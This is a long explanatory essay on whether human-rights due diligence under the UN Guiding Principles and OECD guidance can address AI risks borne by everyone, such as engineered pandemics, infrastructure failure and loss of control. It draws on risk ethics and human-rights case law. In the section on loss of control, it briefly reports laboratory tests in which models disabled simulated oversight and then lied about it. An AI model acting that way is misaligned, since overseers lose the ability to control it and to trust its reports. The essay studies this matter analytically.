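# Can human-rights due diligence handle AI risks borne by everyone at once?

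## What is human-rights due diligence, and which AI risks fall on everyone?

Human-rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for its adverse impacts on human rights. It took its present form in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles with commentary, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June that year. John Ruggie, special representative of the UN Secretary-General, spent six years on the work that led to them, consulting companies, governments, investors, lawyers and affected communities.

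The Principles cover every industry, but UN officials explain them mostly with cases from ordinary commerce, such as a mine that spoils a community's water, an eviction without compensation, or a clothing supplier that passes embroidery to children working at home. In such cases someone can usually find the victims, trace the harm to a business and do something to put it right. Some risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have none of these features. Whether due diligence can handle them depends on the details of the process.

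### The UN Guiding Principles

The Principles rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against human-rights abuse, including abuse by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. People harmed by a business need access to remedy, through courts or other complaint procedures. The first pillar restates states' existing duties under international law. The second applies to companies of every size, whether or not their own government enforces it, and covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two covenants of 1966 and the core international labour standards.

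Under Principle 13, companies should avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts through their own activities, and should address those that occur. They should also try to prevent or mitigate impacts directly linked to their operations, products or services through their business relationships. "Activities" include omissions, so a company can fall short by failing to act. Good works in one area do not offset a failure to respect rights in another. On this view, an AI developer could not justify putting rights at risk by pointing to the diseases its models help to cure.

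Under Principle 17, due diligence consists of assessing impacts, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and telling outsiders about it. The work should begin as early as possible in a new activity and continue, because risks change. A company may include due diligence in its ordinary risk management, but only if that process covers risks to rights-holders, the people whose rights its conduct affects or could affect, as well as material risks to the company itself.

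Principle 18 covers the assessment, which according to the commentary aims to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". The company identifies who may suffer, lists the rights at stake, projects how the activity could harm those people and consults them directly, allowing for language and other barriers. It repeats the assessment before major decisions such as a product launch. If it cannot consult people directly, it should consider reasonable alternatives, such as consulting independent experts and human-rights defenders.

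Under Principle 19, companies should give the findings to someone with the authority and budget to act on them. Under Principle 20, they should track their response using indicators and feedback from the people affected. Principle 21 says companies whose work risks severe impacts should report formally, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response, though they may protect legitimate commercial secrets. Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. Remedy can mean restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, an apology or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. According to the commentary, even the best policies will not foresee or prevent everything.

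### The OECD's six steps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a parallel standard called "responsible business conduct", which is broader than the UN's because it also covers the environment, bribery, consumer interests and disclosure. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) sets out the process in six steps, and its 2026 guidance for companies that build or use AI keeps the same six. The two standards match closely on human rights, but the OECD treats a company's general policy and its remedies as steps in one framework, while the UN puts them in separate principles before and after those on due diligence. The table pairs the two standards and adds the example of an imaginary factory that discharges waste into a river.

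| OECD step | UN Principle | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management systems | 16 | The board adopts a policy on clean water and makes a manager answerable for it |
| 2. Identify and assess actual and potential impacts | 18 | Staff test the river and ask the villages downstream how they use it |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate impacts | 19 | The factory stops the discharge, or pays for a treatment plant |
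| 4. Track implementation and results | 20 | Staff keep sampling and compare the readings with villagers' complaints |
| 5. Communicate how the company addresses impacts | 21 | The company publishes the readings and what it did about them |
| 6. Provide for or cooperate in remediation | 22 | The company cleans the river and compensates people who fell ill |

Both standards are voluntary in the sense that neither is law. The UN text creates no new obligations under international law, and the OECD's standard consists of recommendations from governments to companies. But the United Nations says in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), its guide to interpreting the Principles, that the responsibility is not optional. Companies are expected to meet it whether or not they have signed up to it, and domestic laws on polluted water, contaminated food or discrimination already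 enforce parts of it.

The OECD's standard also lets any person or organisation bring a complaint against a company to a National Contact Point, an office that offers mediation and publishes a final statement. According to the OECD, legal requirements increasingly incorporate its due diligence expectations.

### Impact, severity and involvement

An adverse impact occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. It is actual if it has happened or is happening, as when villagers can no longer drink from a river that a factory has polluted. It is potential if it may happen, as when the factory keeps solvent in a corroding tank on the riverbank that has not yet leaked. Actual impacts call for remedy, and potential ones for prevention or at least mitigation. The United Nations guide uses "human rights risk" to mean a potential impact, so due diligence already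 covers harm that has not yet happened.

Severity has three measures: how grave the impact is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope) and how far anyone can put it right (irremediability). A discharge that poisons a town's only water source for decades is severe on all three, but any one of them can be enough to make an impact severe. Scope includes people whom the harm will reach later, such as through delayed effects of pollution. Money counts towards repair only so far as it can restore people to a situation equivalent to their earlier one, so paying a bereaved family does not make a death remediable. When a company has to rank risks to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood.

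The standards recognise three forms of involvement:

- A company causes an impact when its own activities are enough to produce it, as when one factory's waste is what fouls the river.
- A company contributes when its activities do the harm in combination with those of others, or when they cause, facilitate or encourage someone else to do it. The OECD gives the case of an investor on the board of a steel plant who votes against equipment for treating run-off, which then pollutes a community's drinking water.
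- A company is directly linked to an impact when the harm reaches its operations, products or services through a business relationship, without its having caused or contributed to it. A carmaker that buys the plant's steel but had no say over the run-off would be in this position.

A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help provide remedy. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should use its leverage, meaning its power to change the wrongdoer's conduct, but does not have to provide remedy itself. The line between contributing and being linked is not sharp. The OECD requires a contribution to be substantial, and does not count activities that merely create the general conditions in which harm is possible. It considers how much the company raised the risk, how foreseeable the harm was and what the company did to reduce it. If a terrorist misused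 an AI model, the developer could argue at length over whether it had contributed to the harm or was only linked to it.

### Risks that fall on everyone

A population-wide risk is a chance of serious harm that nearly everyone faces, whether or not they use the technology. Governments already commission assessments of such risks from AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest, and belongs to a series that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts worked on it, advised by nominees of over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Its evidence stops at December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken those whose capabilities it describes. Three of the risks it covers are population-wide.

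One risk that falls on everyone is that AI could help someone make biological weapons. A model can explain laboratory procedures, work out why an experiment failed and tailor its advice to the person asking. If someone used that help to release a contagious pathogen, the disease would spread to people whether or not they had ever used the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

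It is harder to establish how much such skill helps someone make a weapon. Law and treaties restrict direct experiments, so researchers give people harmless stand-in tasks and compare those who have a model with those who have only the internet. Early trials found little or no benefit from the model. A more recent trial, which used models without the relevant safeguards, found a substantial benefit. Some experts still expect the need for equipment, regulated materials and hands-on experience to stop most novices. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, raises the possibility that experts could use AI to make new weapons, in addition to the risk of novices making known ones.

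Companies also assess this risk and have acted on it without proof. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold, although its tests had not definitively shown that it had. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its safeguards on two of its systems that year. In the terms of the Guiding Principles, both companies were mitigating a potential impact.

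A second population-wide risk is the failure of critical infrastructure, such as power, water or payment systems. A long power cut would affect even households without a computer. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software and to write malicious code. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Infrastructure could also fail without an attacker. AI agents, which act with little human oversight, may all make the same mistake at once if they share an underlying model. Evidence of such failures outside the laboratory was still limited at the end of 2025. By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) listed critical systems among the areas where risk was already more pronounced, citing more high-risk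 deployments and growing overreliance.

The third is loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree widely about where this leads. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not yet cause such a loss of control but were improving in the relevant respects. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global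 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devoted a section to assessing this risk.

Of these three risks, the evidence is strong for AI-assisted cyberattack, where there are real incidents to study, and thinnest for loss of control, where it consists of laboratory work and theoretical argument. Due diligence has to be able to work with both kinds of evidence.

This assessment does not start from human rights. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left AI's broader effects on human rights to other bodies. Yet a pandemic would kill people, and the right to life is on any list of human rights. The split between "safety" and "rights" seems to exist more because different people do the work than because different things are at stake.

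A harm can affect millions of people without being population-wide. Suppose a bank's AI system gives lower scores to loan applicants from one ethnic group. The system may harm millions of people, but it harms them individually. Each person has an application on file and a decision that someone can compare with those for similar applicants. The bank can consult the group, correct the scores, reopen the refused applications and compensate people for their losses. People who never apply for credit run no risk from the system. This case is much closer to the polluted river than to the pandemic, and due diligence can treat it in much the same way as the river.

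"Population-wide" also differs in meaning from "systemic". In EU AI law, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for the effects of widespread AI use across society and the economy, such as job losses, and classify biological weapons and loss of control separately.

### Four difficulties

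Human-rights due diligence is built around specific people, so population-wide risks strain it in four ways. First, there is no distinct group to consult, because a catastrophe could harm everyone. Second, the harm is only probable, and may remain so for years, with no identifiable victim and no agreed estimate of the odds. Third, several companies' models, and often a criminal's own act, may each add to a danger that none of them would create alone. Fourth, repair may be impossible, because no payment or apology can bring back the dead or restore control over machines that have escaped it.

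## Is a tiny risk to billions of people a human-rights impact?

The definition of a potential adverse impact sets no minimum probability, so read literally, it covers a one-in-a-million chance of death as well as a corroding tank beside a river. Whether it should cover such a small risk is a question in moral philosophy. Courts have their own tests of who counts as a victim, but philosophers ask the more basic question of what, if anything, is wrong with exposing people to a risk of harm that may never happen.

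### Eight billion people and two kinds of risk

Suppose a new technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the chances are independent, so one person's death makes nobody else's more likely. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. Because there are so many separate chances, the standard deviation is only about 89, and the toll would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. This section calls this the scattered risk.

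Now suppose the technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people at once, and otherwise kills nobody. We call this the shared risk.

| | Scattered risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that somebody dies | Practically certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Most likely number of deaths | About 8,000 | None |

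Air pollution is roughly like the scattered risk. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI is closer to the shared one, although either might kill some people and spare others, and nobody knows the odds. In many technical fields "risk" means the expected loss, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1975 study of reactor safety. In that sense the scattered and shared risks are equal, and it is hard to explain why they can still feel different.

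### A right against risk

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping flatmate. The gun does not fire, the flatmate sleeps on, and the woman never does it again. Bowen uses the case to isolate pure risk, which is exposure to a danger that never materialises. He thinks everyone should agree that what the woman did matters morally, though there is dispute about why.

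One answer is that she infringed a right. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, a claim he calls the Risk Thesis. If he is correct, we can explain why the game of roulette was wrong although it hurt nobody, why an experimenter needs a volunteer's consent before exposing her to radiation, and why a bystander may use some force to stop the shooter.

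Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. Robert Nozick, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate a person's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car or light a gas stove, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Judith Jarvis Thomson took this as a reason to deny that people have a right not to be put at risk. It seemed odd to her that drivers would infringe the rights of everyone they pass, and that they would owe those people compensation when nothing had happened to them.

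McCarthy's reply uses Thomson's own account of rights. Suppose you are away on holiday and your neighbour needs a little of a drug in your cupboard to save her life. She may take it even though it is yours, but she will owe you for it afterwards. Infringing a right can therefore be permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain 1-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good an act must do to justify it. A pleasant drive in the country is enough to justify a one-in-a-million risk to someone who lives by the road. Speeding usually needs a stronger justification, such as a dying passenger. Some exposures, such as high doses of radiation, are so dangerous that normally no amount of good would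 justify them without consent.

By this measure, the scattered risk and the shared risk both very slightly infringe the rights of all 8 billion people. McCarthy's theory gives no reason to treat the two differently, because the size of the infringement depends on each person's expected harm. The theory also doesn't settle whether either risk is permissible, since that depends on the technology's benefits.

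### Thresholds, consent, compensation and exchange

Thomson and McCarthy both reject many people's first thought, which is that we have a right against high risks of harm but none against low ones. It is hard to say where the line should go, and a sliding scale seems to make a line unnecessary. A line can also give strange results. If a risk of one in a million is below it, then playing Russian roulette on someone with one bullet in a million chambers infringes no right of hers.

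Another of McCarthy's arguments concerns risks to large populations. Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose a risk infringes a person's right only if it is at least one in 100,000. Using the pond then infringes the neighbour's right, while using the river infringes no one's, even though the expected number of deaths is one for the river and only a hundred-thousandth for the pond. McCarthy thinks that if Smith may not use the pond, he may not use the river either. The natural explanation is that the rights of the million people somehow add up. He admits that philosophers understand this kind of adding poorly, so he does not treat the example as decisive.

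Under Smith's threshold, the theory of rights would cover neither the scattered risk, which will kill about 8,000 people, nor the shared risk, which could kill everyone. A threshold based on total expected deaths would cover both, but it would no longer describe what any one person can claim. Regulators also use numerical limits, but whether exceeding one wrongs anyone is a separate question.

Requiring consent doesn't solve the problem at this scale either. McCarthy thinks that someone who imposes a risk should normally ask first, even where the benefits would justify going ahead without permission. In his view, this duty lapses when asking would be too onerous. He notes that asking is often onerous, because it can be hard to know who will bear the risk and even harder to reach very large numbers of people. Requiring unanimous consent from 8 billion people would give each of them a veto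 over everything. Without that requirement, whether the risk is permissible depends only on the trade-off between benefit and burden.

Compensation is more promising, and McCarthy compares two ways to provide it. Under a rule of direct payment, whoever imposes a risk pays for it at once, so a person facing a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 receives $10. Under what he calls the Natural Lottery Rule, whoever imposes the risk pays only if harm results, but then pays in full. He argues that if people can rely on that payment, the rule leaves them no worse off whether or not harm occurs. It is also far cheaper to run, because nobody has to trace every exposure or estimate its probability.

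A promise to compensate people afterwards works for broken windows but not for deaths. It would be worthless against the shared risk, because nobody would survive to pay or to collect. Paying people directly for bearing the risk would still be possible in principle. If the loss of a life counted as $10 million, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, each person's one-in-a-million risk would be worth $10, and the total would be $80 billion. But calculating the total requires knowing the probability, which nobody knows for the most serious AI risks.

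The remaining proposal is a fair exchange of risks. Drivers endanger one another, and in return each is free to drive. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for a related balance, with principles that respect the rights of both the people exposed to a risk and the people who impose it. The idea of an exchange fits traffic well, but it is less clear what a farmer who has never used an AI model receives for her part in the shared risk. She may gain from new medicines or cheaper goods. Still, the exchange is lopsided, because a few companies impose the risk and she imposes nothing comparable on them.

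### The view that only harm wrongs anyone

A simpler way to avoid paralysis is to say that people have a right not to be harmed by others, but no separate right not to be put at risk. An act then infringes someone's right only if it actually harms them. McCarthy rejects this view but grants that judging acts by their actual consequences has much in its favor, and he reports that Thomson found it very hard to see what was wrong with doing so.

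On this view, the scattered risk wrongs about 8,000 people, although nobody can name them beforehand, while the shared risk almost certainly wrongs no one. Defenders can still favour precaution, because a conscientious person tries not to wrong others by accident. But they must also say that the roulette player's flatmate, who woke up unharmed, has no personal complaint, and most people will find that hard to accept. Nobody who lived through the shared risk would have a personal complaint either.

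### Is risk itself a harm?

If risk were itself a harm, the flatmate would have a complaint after all. In due diligence, exposure would then be an actual impact rather than a potential one, so a company that imposed the shared risk would immediately owe 8 billion people a remedy, even if the catastrophe never came.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that risk is itself a harm because people want not to be at risk and are worse off when others frustrate that desire. Stephen Perry and others object that this argument fails whether it relies on a person's actual desires or on the desires she would have with full information. If actual desires count, someone who happens not to mind a risk isn't harmed by it, and people can want almost anything. If fully informed desires count, there is no risk left for her to want to avoid, since she would already know whether a gun pointed at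 her was going to fire.

Bowen, who also denies that risk is a harm, thinks Finkelstein can answer this objection. She can accept that risk does not harm people who are indifferent to it. She can also ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts before the event except how it would turn out. Bowen objects instead that most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury, and he argues that frustrating such a derivative desire does not make a person's life go worse.

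John Oberdiek offers a different explanation in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012). He holds that imposing a risk on someone closes off some of her future options and so diminishes her autonomy. According to a review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, he insists on testing the idea against pure risk, so that the wrong cannot lie in the victim's distress. The reviewer objects that the lost options come back once the danger has passed. Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to diminish, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is plainly wrong. But Oberdiek's account may suit population-wide risks better than roulette, because nobody can avoid them.

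Bowen also objects to any view that treats risk as a harm. Suppose one person faces a 50% risk of electrocution and another a 25% risk, and both are electrocuted. If electrocution is a harm of 100 and the risk adds harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered a harm of 150 and the second a harm of 125. That seems wrong, since the same thing happened to both.

Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims end at 100. But Bowen points out that the electrocution itself then made one victim worse off by 50 and the other by 75, which is no less strange. The same arithmetic gives a similarly odd result for the shared risk. If the danger passes and all 8 billion people survive, the tiny harms they have already suffered are together as bad as 8,000 deaths.

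Philosophers still dispute whether a risk of harm is itself a harm. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, argues that a risk, understood as someone's estimate, exists only in that person's mind and so cannot set back anyone else's interests. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the desire-based account, while granting that it is widely unpopular. On balance, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, mainly because of the electrocution case.

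Despite that result, the flatmate still has a complaint. Bowen suggests that people have a right that others could not easily have harmed them, so their wellbeing must be safe both in what actually happens and in possibilities close to it. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone may never fall, but it is not safe in the way that a ball at the bottom of a hole is. How close a possibility is need not match how probable it is. A one-in-a-million catastrophe might be close in Bowen's sense if a single careless decision could set it off, but remote if it required a dozen unconnected failures.

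### Judging by prospects or by results

Much of the recent argument about risk takes place within contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual people's objections one to one, without adding them together. They would therefore save Ann's life rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache. When outcomes are uncertain, they have to decide whether to consider the objections people have while they face the risk or the objections of those who end up dead.

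Johann Frick chooses the former. His position, ex ante contractualism, judges a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.
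- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely and is useless to 1,000 others, whose names are known.

Frick asks what we would choose for one child if we cared only about her. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. The same is true for each of the million children, so Vaccine 2 is best for each of them. If a child later dies, we can truthfully say that we did what was in her interest at the time. Vaccine 3 comes last because the 1,000 named children could see from the start that it would not help them.

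Ex post contractualists look at how people will fare in the end. With Vaccine 2, some child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1. Elizabeth Ashford reads Scanlon's original theory as ex post, though she criticises the approach. Scanlon has since moved away from it under Frick's influence.

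On Rüger's ten-point scale, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything lowers the expected score of each of the 8 billion people by 0.00001 points. Anyone who gains more than that from the technology has better prospects with it than without it. This is true whether the risk is scattered or shared, so if everyone gains that much, both risks are permissible ex ante. Treating the two risks as equal assumes that people care only about their own survival. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues would count the shared risk as worse.

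The ex post verdict depends on the version of the theory. If the objections that count are those of people we can be practically certain will exist, the scattered risk is very hard to justify, because about 8,000 people will have the strongest possible objection. Almost certainly, no one will have an objection to the shared risk. A company could then improve its moral position by turning the scattered risk into the shared one, which is absurd. Zameska describes a stricter version that counts the full value of an outcome however improbable it is, which rules out both risks but also the Sunday drive.

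Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists don't get what they want whether they judge principles by people's prospects or by the results. If they judge by prospects, the best principles for each individual are usually roughly those with the best total results, so contractualists end up adding up benefits and harms across people, which they hoped to avoid. If they judge by results, someone can reject almost any principle, since few of us would agree to what we knew would be our own death so that others could have a new bridge or avoid chickenpox. Fried concludes that society can regulate ordinary risky conduct only by trading serious risks to a few against small benefits to many.

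Her claim that ex ante reasoning ends in adding-up holds when risks fall evenly. When they fall unevenly, ex ante reasoning can go badly wrong about numbers. Smith's neighbour at the pond faces ten times the risk of anyone on the river, so she has the strongest individual objection. Ex ante reasoning therefore favours the river, even though 100,000 times as many people would be expected to die. A theory that reasons this way will tend to favour spreading a danger thinly over everyone.

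Rüger finds another weakness in ex ante contractualism. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He makes you choose between one shot that kills the person in the weak box and 25 shots that leave the others slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if the weak box is shot and 9.52 if the others are, so ex ante contractualists must let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the hostages' identities should change the answer, and prefers an amended ex post view. The example is a reason not to take deaths less seriously merely because nobody yet knows who will die.

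The two standpoints also differ over compensation for people who are harmed. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation.

The possibility that everyone dies does not make the shared risk worse under either view. Contractualists do not add up deaths, and people who do add them up get 8,000 expected deaths in both cases. Anyone who thinks a risk of extinction is worse than the expected deaths alone would make it needs a further reason, such as the loss of all later generations.

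### Standard threats

Henry Shue argues in *Basic Rights* (1980) that a person enjoys a right only if society guarantees it against "standard threats". A traveller who is lucky enough to cross a lawless district unharmed has not enjoyed a right to physical security there. The guarantee needs to cover only threats that are ordinary, serious and possible to counter, because covering every conceivable danger would bring back the problem of paralysis. Which threats these are is largely a question of fact, and the answer changes with circumstances.

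Shue's test depends on the kind of threat and does not need a precise probability, which is useful when nobody has one. Pandemics and long power cuts are standard threats, and an AI model that helped someone cause either would be a new source of a familiar danger. Loss of control over AI fits less well because it has never happened, experts disagree about whether it could, and it is unclear whether anyone yet knows how to guard against it. It could become a standard threat as the evidence grows, but Shue's test gives little help in deciding when.

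### What "potential adverse impact" would mean

These positions lead to quite different readings of the phrase.

| Position | What counts as a potential adverse impact | Does the shared risk count? |
|---|---|---|
| Right against any risk (McCarthy) | Nothing, strictly: imposing a risk already infringes a right | As an actual infringement, though perhaps a permissible one |
| Right against high risks only | A chance of harm above some level for each person | No, if the level is above one in a million |
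| Only harm wrongs anyone | A wrong that has not happened yet and may never happen | Yes, but as a wrong that will almost certainly not occur |
| Risk is itself a harm (Finkelstein) | Exposure that has not yet begun | As an actual impact, for everyone who minds it |
| Ex ante contractualism (Frick) | A worsening of some person's prospects | Only for people who gain too little in return |
| Ex post contractualism | A result that someone could reasonably reject | Yes on the strict version, hardly at all on the other |
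| Standard threats (Shue) | A gap in protection against an ordinary, serious danger | Depends on the kind of catastrophe |

The UN's distinction between actual and potential impacts fits best with the view that people are wronged only when they are harmed, combined with a duty to take care. A company can therefore accept that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is a potential impact on the right to life without believing that people have a right against risk or that risk is itself a harm. Only a risk threshold or a "practically certain" test would clearly exclude it, and both give poor results when very many people are at risk.

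If such a risk counts as an impact, it is harder to determine what a company must do about it. Almost every position that avoids prohibiting ordinary activities takes benefits into account, accepting a risk if enough good comes of it or if each person gains more than she stands to lose. The Guiding Principles' rule against offsetting harm to rights with good works, if applied strictly, would forbid a Sunday drive as well as the shared risk from AI. A looser reading would let an AI developer use the benefits of its models to justify that risk. The Principles set no standard for how large the benefits must be to justify the risk that remains after mitigation.

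## How have human-rights courts treated risks that everyone shares?

Most of the relevant decisions come from two bodies. The UN Human Rights Committee is a panel of 18 independent experts who monitor compliance with the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It considers complaints from individuals against states that have accepted the procedure, but its decisions are not strictly binding. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, issues binding judgments under the European Convention on Human Rights.

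These cases raise two separate questions. The first is whether the person complaining is a "victim", meaning someone affected personally enough by the alleged violation to bring a case. The second is whether the state breached a duty to act. If the person is not a victim, the case usually ends there, so a failed complaint does not show that the state had no duty. Neither body accepts an *actio popularis*, a case brought on behalf of the public by someone who is not personally affected.

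### Missiles and bomb tests

In 1984 the Dutch government agreed to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles near Woensdrecht if arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed. About 20,000 people joined a lawsuit against the plan. After losing in the Dutch courts, 6,588 of them complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the base would become a target in a war and so endangered their right to life. The base was ready by December 1987, but the missiles never arrived because the two countries signed a treaty that month.

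In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee rejected the Dutch government's argument that the complaint was an *actio popularis* (a claim brought on behalf of the public). It held that any number of people may complain together if each of them is a victim. Each must show that the state's conduct has already harmed their enjoyment of a right, or that such harm is imminent, and the violation must be "specific to each of them". The Committee found that neither the preparations at Woensdrecht nor the nuclear weapons already in the country met this test. It also noted that the complaint procedure was not designed for public debate about matters such as disarmament.

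"Specific to each of them" could mean that each complainant's own life must be in danger, or that each must be in more danger than other people. The Committee's remark about large numbers fits the first reading better. If that reading is right, people can share a risk with millions of others and still be victims, and the Dutch complaint failed because the danger was not imminent.

In 1995 France announced underground nuclear tests at two Pacific atolls. Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who lived in Tahiti, complained that radiation could reach them through the air and the fish they ate. They also feared that more explosions would crack the atolls further and make a catastrophic accident more likely. France carried out six tests while the complaint was pending.

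In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee required "a real threat" to the right to life. It also referred to an imminent threat and does not seem to have meant anything different, though a real threat sounds a little easier to prove. The Committee found that Bordes and Temeharo had not substantiated their claim. It noted that scientists disagreed sharply about the possible catastrophe and said it could not determine who was right. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Strasbourg court, had already rejected an almost identical complaint. According to European Sources Online, a database on European affairs, the Commission held that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough and that it was not its job to rule on the science.

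In a third complaint, more than 2,000 Dutch citizens objected to their government's view that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. They argued that imminence had to mean something different for nuclear weapons than for anything else. An obvious reason to agree is that nobody can file a complaint in the minutes before a missile lands. In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the UN Human Rights Committee repeated its 1993 test and rejected the complaint without answering the argument.

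### Living near a reactor

The European Court's early cases concerned nuclear power. In 1992 the Swiss government extended the licence of the Mühleberg plant for ten years and let it produce 10% more electricity, dismissing more than 28,000 objections. Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court. Ten people living within five kilometres of the plant complained under Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing before a tribunal. That guarantee applied only if the licensing decision directly determined one of their rights.

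In *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to eight that people living near a nuclear power plant could not insist on a hearing before a Swiss court, because they had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent". The Court used this test to decide whether they had a right to a hearing, although lawyers often treat it as a test of who counts as a victim. The Court had unanimously accepted that the residents were victims, because the Swiss government had allowed them to object. It did not rule on whether Switzerland had a duty to protect them from an accident.

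Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, dissented. He cited the residents' point that the authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people living closest to the plant, which suggests officials thought those people were at special risk. He asked whether residents would have to be irradiated before they could go to court.

Three years later, neighbours of another Swiss plant, Beznau II, tried to meet the test with an expert report on its particular defects, including back-up equipment too close to the main systems and weak protection against a plane crash. In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights rejected their case by twelve votes to five. It considered that their complaint was mainly about a general danger from all nuclear plants, and held that each country should decide democratically how to regulate nuclear power. The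 five dissenters replied that it is virtually impossible to prove that an accident at a dangerous installation is imminent, since nobody had foreseen past catastrophes.

The dissenters seem right about imminence. A reactor disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year will not look imminent on any ordinary day before it happens. The majority's concern about democracy is more persuasive, because a judge who weighs the risk of an accident against the need for electricity is making energy policy. But a narrower review was available. Judge Foighel had pointed out in the Mühleberg case that the residents wanted a court to check only whether the government had followed its own licensing law.

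### Foreseeable threats to life

In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment No. 36, its current interpretation of the right to life. General comments do not bind states as a treaty does, but they carry weight because the Committee supervises the treaty. Under this one, states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private individuals and companies. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must take reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on it.

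In General Comment 36, the Committee also considers the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life, and expects states to stop these weapons from spreading, including to private groups. This is relevant to AI-assisted biological weapons, although the comment does not discuss them. If a government had good evidence that a model could help terrorists make such a weapon, it would find it hard to argue that the right to life did not require it to act.

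Foreseeability is a much easier standard to meet than imminence, but it determines when a state has a duty, and a complainant must still be a victim. The Committee treated these as separate questions long before 2018. In 1984, it described nuclear weapons as among the greatest threats to the right to life. It repeated this in its decision on the French nuclear tests, just after finding that Bordes and Temeharo could not complain about them.

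### An association of older women

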